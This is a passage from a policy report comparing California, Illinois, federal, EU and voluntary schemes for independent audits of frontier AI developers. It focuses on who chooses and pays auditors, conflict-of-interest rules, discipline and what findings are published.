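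But the rule ends with the audit, so the evaluator could start negotiating a job with the company the next day. The original bill would have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). The longer ban would have made it harder to reward a lenient auditor with a job, but it might also have discouraged some experts from auditing.

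Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. The Government Operations Agency oversees other auditors and can remove them from the register after giving them a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

AB 1405 may also make softened reports easier to discover. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for ten years, and they must not punish employees who report misconduct to the state. An employee who saw a manager tone down a finding could therefore take the evidence to the state. But auditors don't have to give their reports to anyone except the company they audited, and the public register will describe auditors and their procedures but not their findings about any developer.

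California built this system before requiring anyone to use it. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, found that the state had not yet required independent AI audits, despite several attempts. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, had included an audit requirement. Trade associations had objected that there were too few standards for audits or auditors. Writing rules for auditors first is a reasonable response to that objection, but frontier developers can avoid the rules until a law requires them to commission audits.

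### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Act.

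The developer selects and pays the auditor. The Act forbids payment that depends on the audit's results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic therefore couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor while it holds shares in Goodfire. It's less clear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, with which it runs a joint business group, because the Act does not define "financial interest". The audit provisions contain no general ban on auditors selling other services to the developer and no limit on how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

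The Act helps with access. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, without copying it or taking notes. An auditor that depends on the developer for access, as METR does, would have a legal right to see the evidence once hired, but the developer would still choose which auditor to hire.

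The audit is narrow. Each developer must write a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with biological weapons. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with this framework and the other duties in the same section of the Act, and assesses the developer's internal controls. If a developer follows a framework that sets a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, an honest auditor could report full compliance without testing the model. The Illinois law shares this weakness with New York City's hiring law, under which an accurate audit can also miss serious harm.

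The disclosure requirements go far beyond California's. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The report must also include the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature.

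But the developer makes the redactions, even in the copy it sends to the state. The Act also lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor, and the audit provisions give the auditor no right to challenge a redaction in public. METR negotiated that right in its voluntary agreement with Anthropic, which on this point protects the auditor more than the Act does.

The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation, such as skipping an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. The first penalty might be no more than the cost of the audit. Levi and colleagues describe these penalties as falling on developers, and the audit provisions create no licence that a lenient auditor could lose. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist for frontier AI, so it is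 hard to prove that an auditor did too little.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would combine a compulsory audit with a licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

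The bill would require "very large frontier developers" to undergo continuing assessments by licensed IVOs, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. PRIA's *HR9925*, another automated summary, puts the threshold at $5 billion in revenue. It adds that the Commerce Department would license IVOs and set rules on conflicts of interest, while the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would monitor whether there were enough IVOs.

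The sponsors' earlier draft, from June, describes the relationship more clearly. The developer would have retained a licensed IVO twice a year and given it access to unredacted records and staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed and disciplined the IVOs, reviewed their results, referred problems to the Attorney General, and published only aggregate findings. If the final bill keeps this structure, developers will still choose their IVOs and most likely pay them.

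The bill comes closest to the market that Clark and Hadfield described, since the largest developers could not opt out and an IVO's whole business would depend on its licence. An IVO would also judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, which is more useful than checking whether the developer followed its own rules. But licensing only works if CAISI can oversee the IVOs, and its small budget would have to cover checking their work as well as running its own evaluations.

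BillTrack50 reports that the bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas such as auditing. Congress could therefore replace the Illinois audit with a federal one before the first Illinois audit takes place. The largest developers might then face a more demanding audit, while developers large enough to be covered by the Illinois law but too small for the federal IVO rule could face a weaker one, depending on what the final bill requires of smaller companies.

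### European rules and the White House Accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to use qualified independent outside evaluators for models that could pose risks on a very large scale. They can make exceptions if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have looked for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one.

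The developer searches for an evaluator and chooses whom to appoint, and the code lets the two parties set the fee. A developer could in principle set requirements that few evaluators meet and then use the second exception. The European Commission can question the developer about this, but a lenient evaluator has no licence for the Commission to revoke.

The AI Act's other system uses notified bodies, which are mostly private certifiers that EU member states designate to check products against the law. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they assess certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when the developer has not fully applied the official technical standards. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring tools, can check their own compliance. Notified bodies have no general role in testing frontier models.

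Developers may choose any notified body, and they pay it for its work. But if the biometric system will be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, whose mistakes could deprive someone of their freedom, a public authority acts as the notified body. This is the only scheme here in which the law takes the choice away from the developer.

The Act also makes opinion shopping harder. A developer must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about approvals they have refused. A developer can still choose a lenient notified body at the start, but it can't secretly apply to several and keep the best result. Notified bodies may not design the systems they assess or sell consulting that conflicts with their independence, and national authorities can suspend or withdraw their designation.

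The White House Accord has no such mechanisms. Its pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator is voluntary, so each company decides how to fulfil it. OpenAI counts its four embedded evaluations towards the accord, and it chose all four evaluators itself.

### How the schemes compare

The table covers the enacted laws, the federal bill and the voluntary schemes.

| Scheme | Does the developer choose? | Who pays? | Main conflicts barred | Who can discipline the auditor? | What is published or reported? |
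|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Yes, and it can choose nobody | Usually the developer | Pay that depends on results; dependence on the company for management or operations | Government Operations Agency | The IVO's methods and funding changes, without its findings |
| California AB 1405 | Yes | Usually the developer | Impaired independence; auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit | Government Operations Agency, or the Board of Accountancy for accountants | Details of the auditor, without its findings |
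| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | The developer | Financial interests in each other; pay that depends on results | No licensing body | A summary and a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | Rules that the Commerce Department would set | The Commerce Department | Aggregate findings, in the June draft |
| EU code of practice | Yes | The parties decide | Lack of independence, in general terms | No licensing body | Mainly what the developer reports |
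| EU notified bodies | Yes, except for police, immigration and asylum systems | Usually the developer | Designing the system or advising on it | National authorities | Details of certificates |
| White House Accord | Yes | Each company decides | None that bind | Nobody | Each company decides |

California and Illinois both adopted bans on fees that depend on results, but these bans do not protect an auditor from losing future work. Under the Illinois Act, a developer could pay an auditor in full for a critical report, then hire another firm the next year without explaining why.

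Anthropic has proposed going further than any of these schemes on payment. In June 2026 it published a framework for regulating advanced AI that would require developers to engage independent evaluators. According to the California committee's analysis, Anthropic also suggested government funding, or money pooled from several sources, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. Three months later it agreed to pay Accenture directly for its first embedded evaluation. No public pool existed, but developers could have started one themselves.

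It is too early to tell whether these laws make auditors more honest. California's criteria for IVOs are due by January 2028, when the Illinois audit requirement also begins, and California's register opens in 2029. The Illinois audits will produce the first public series of reports, since each large developer must publish one every year. Researchers will be able to use them to see which developers change auditors after a critical report, much as Gerchick and colleagues did with New York's bias audits.
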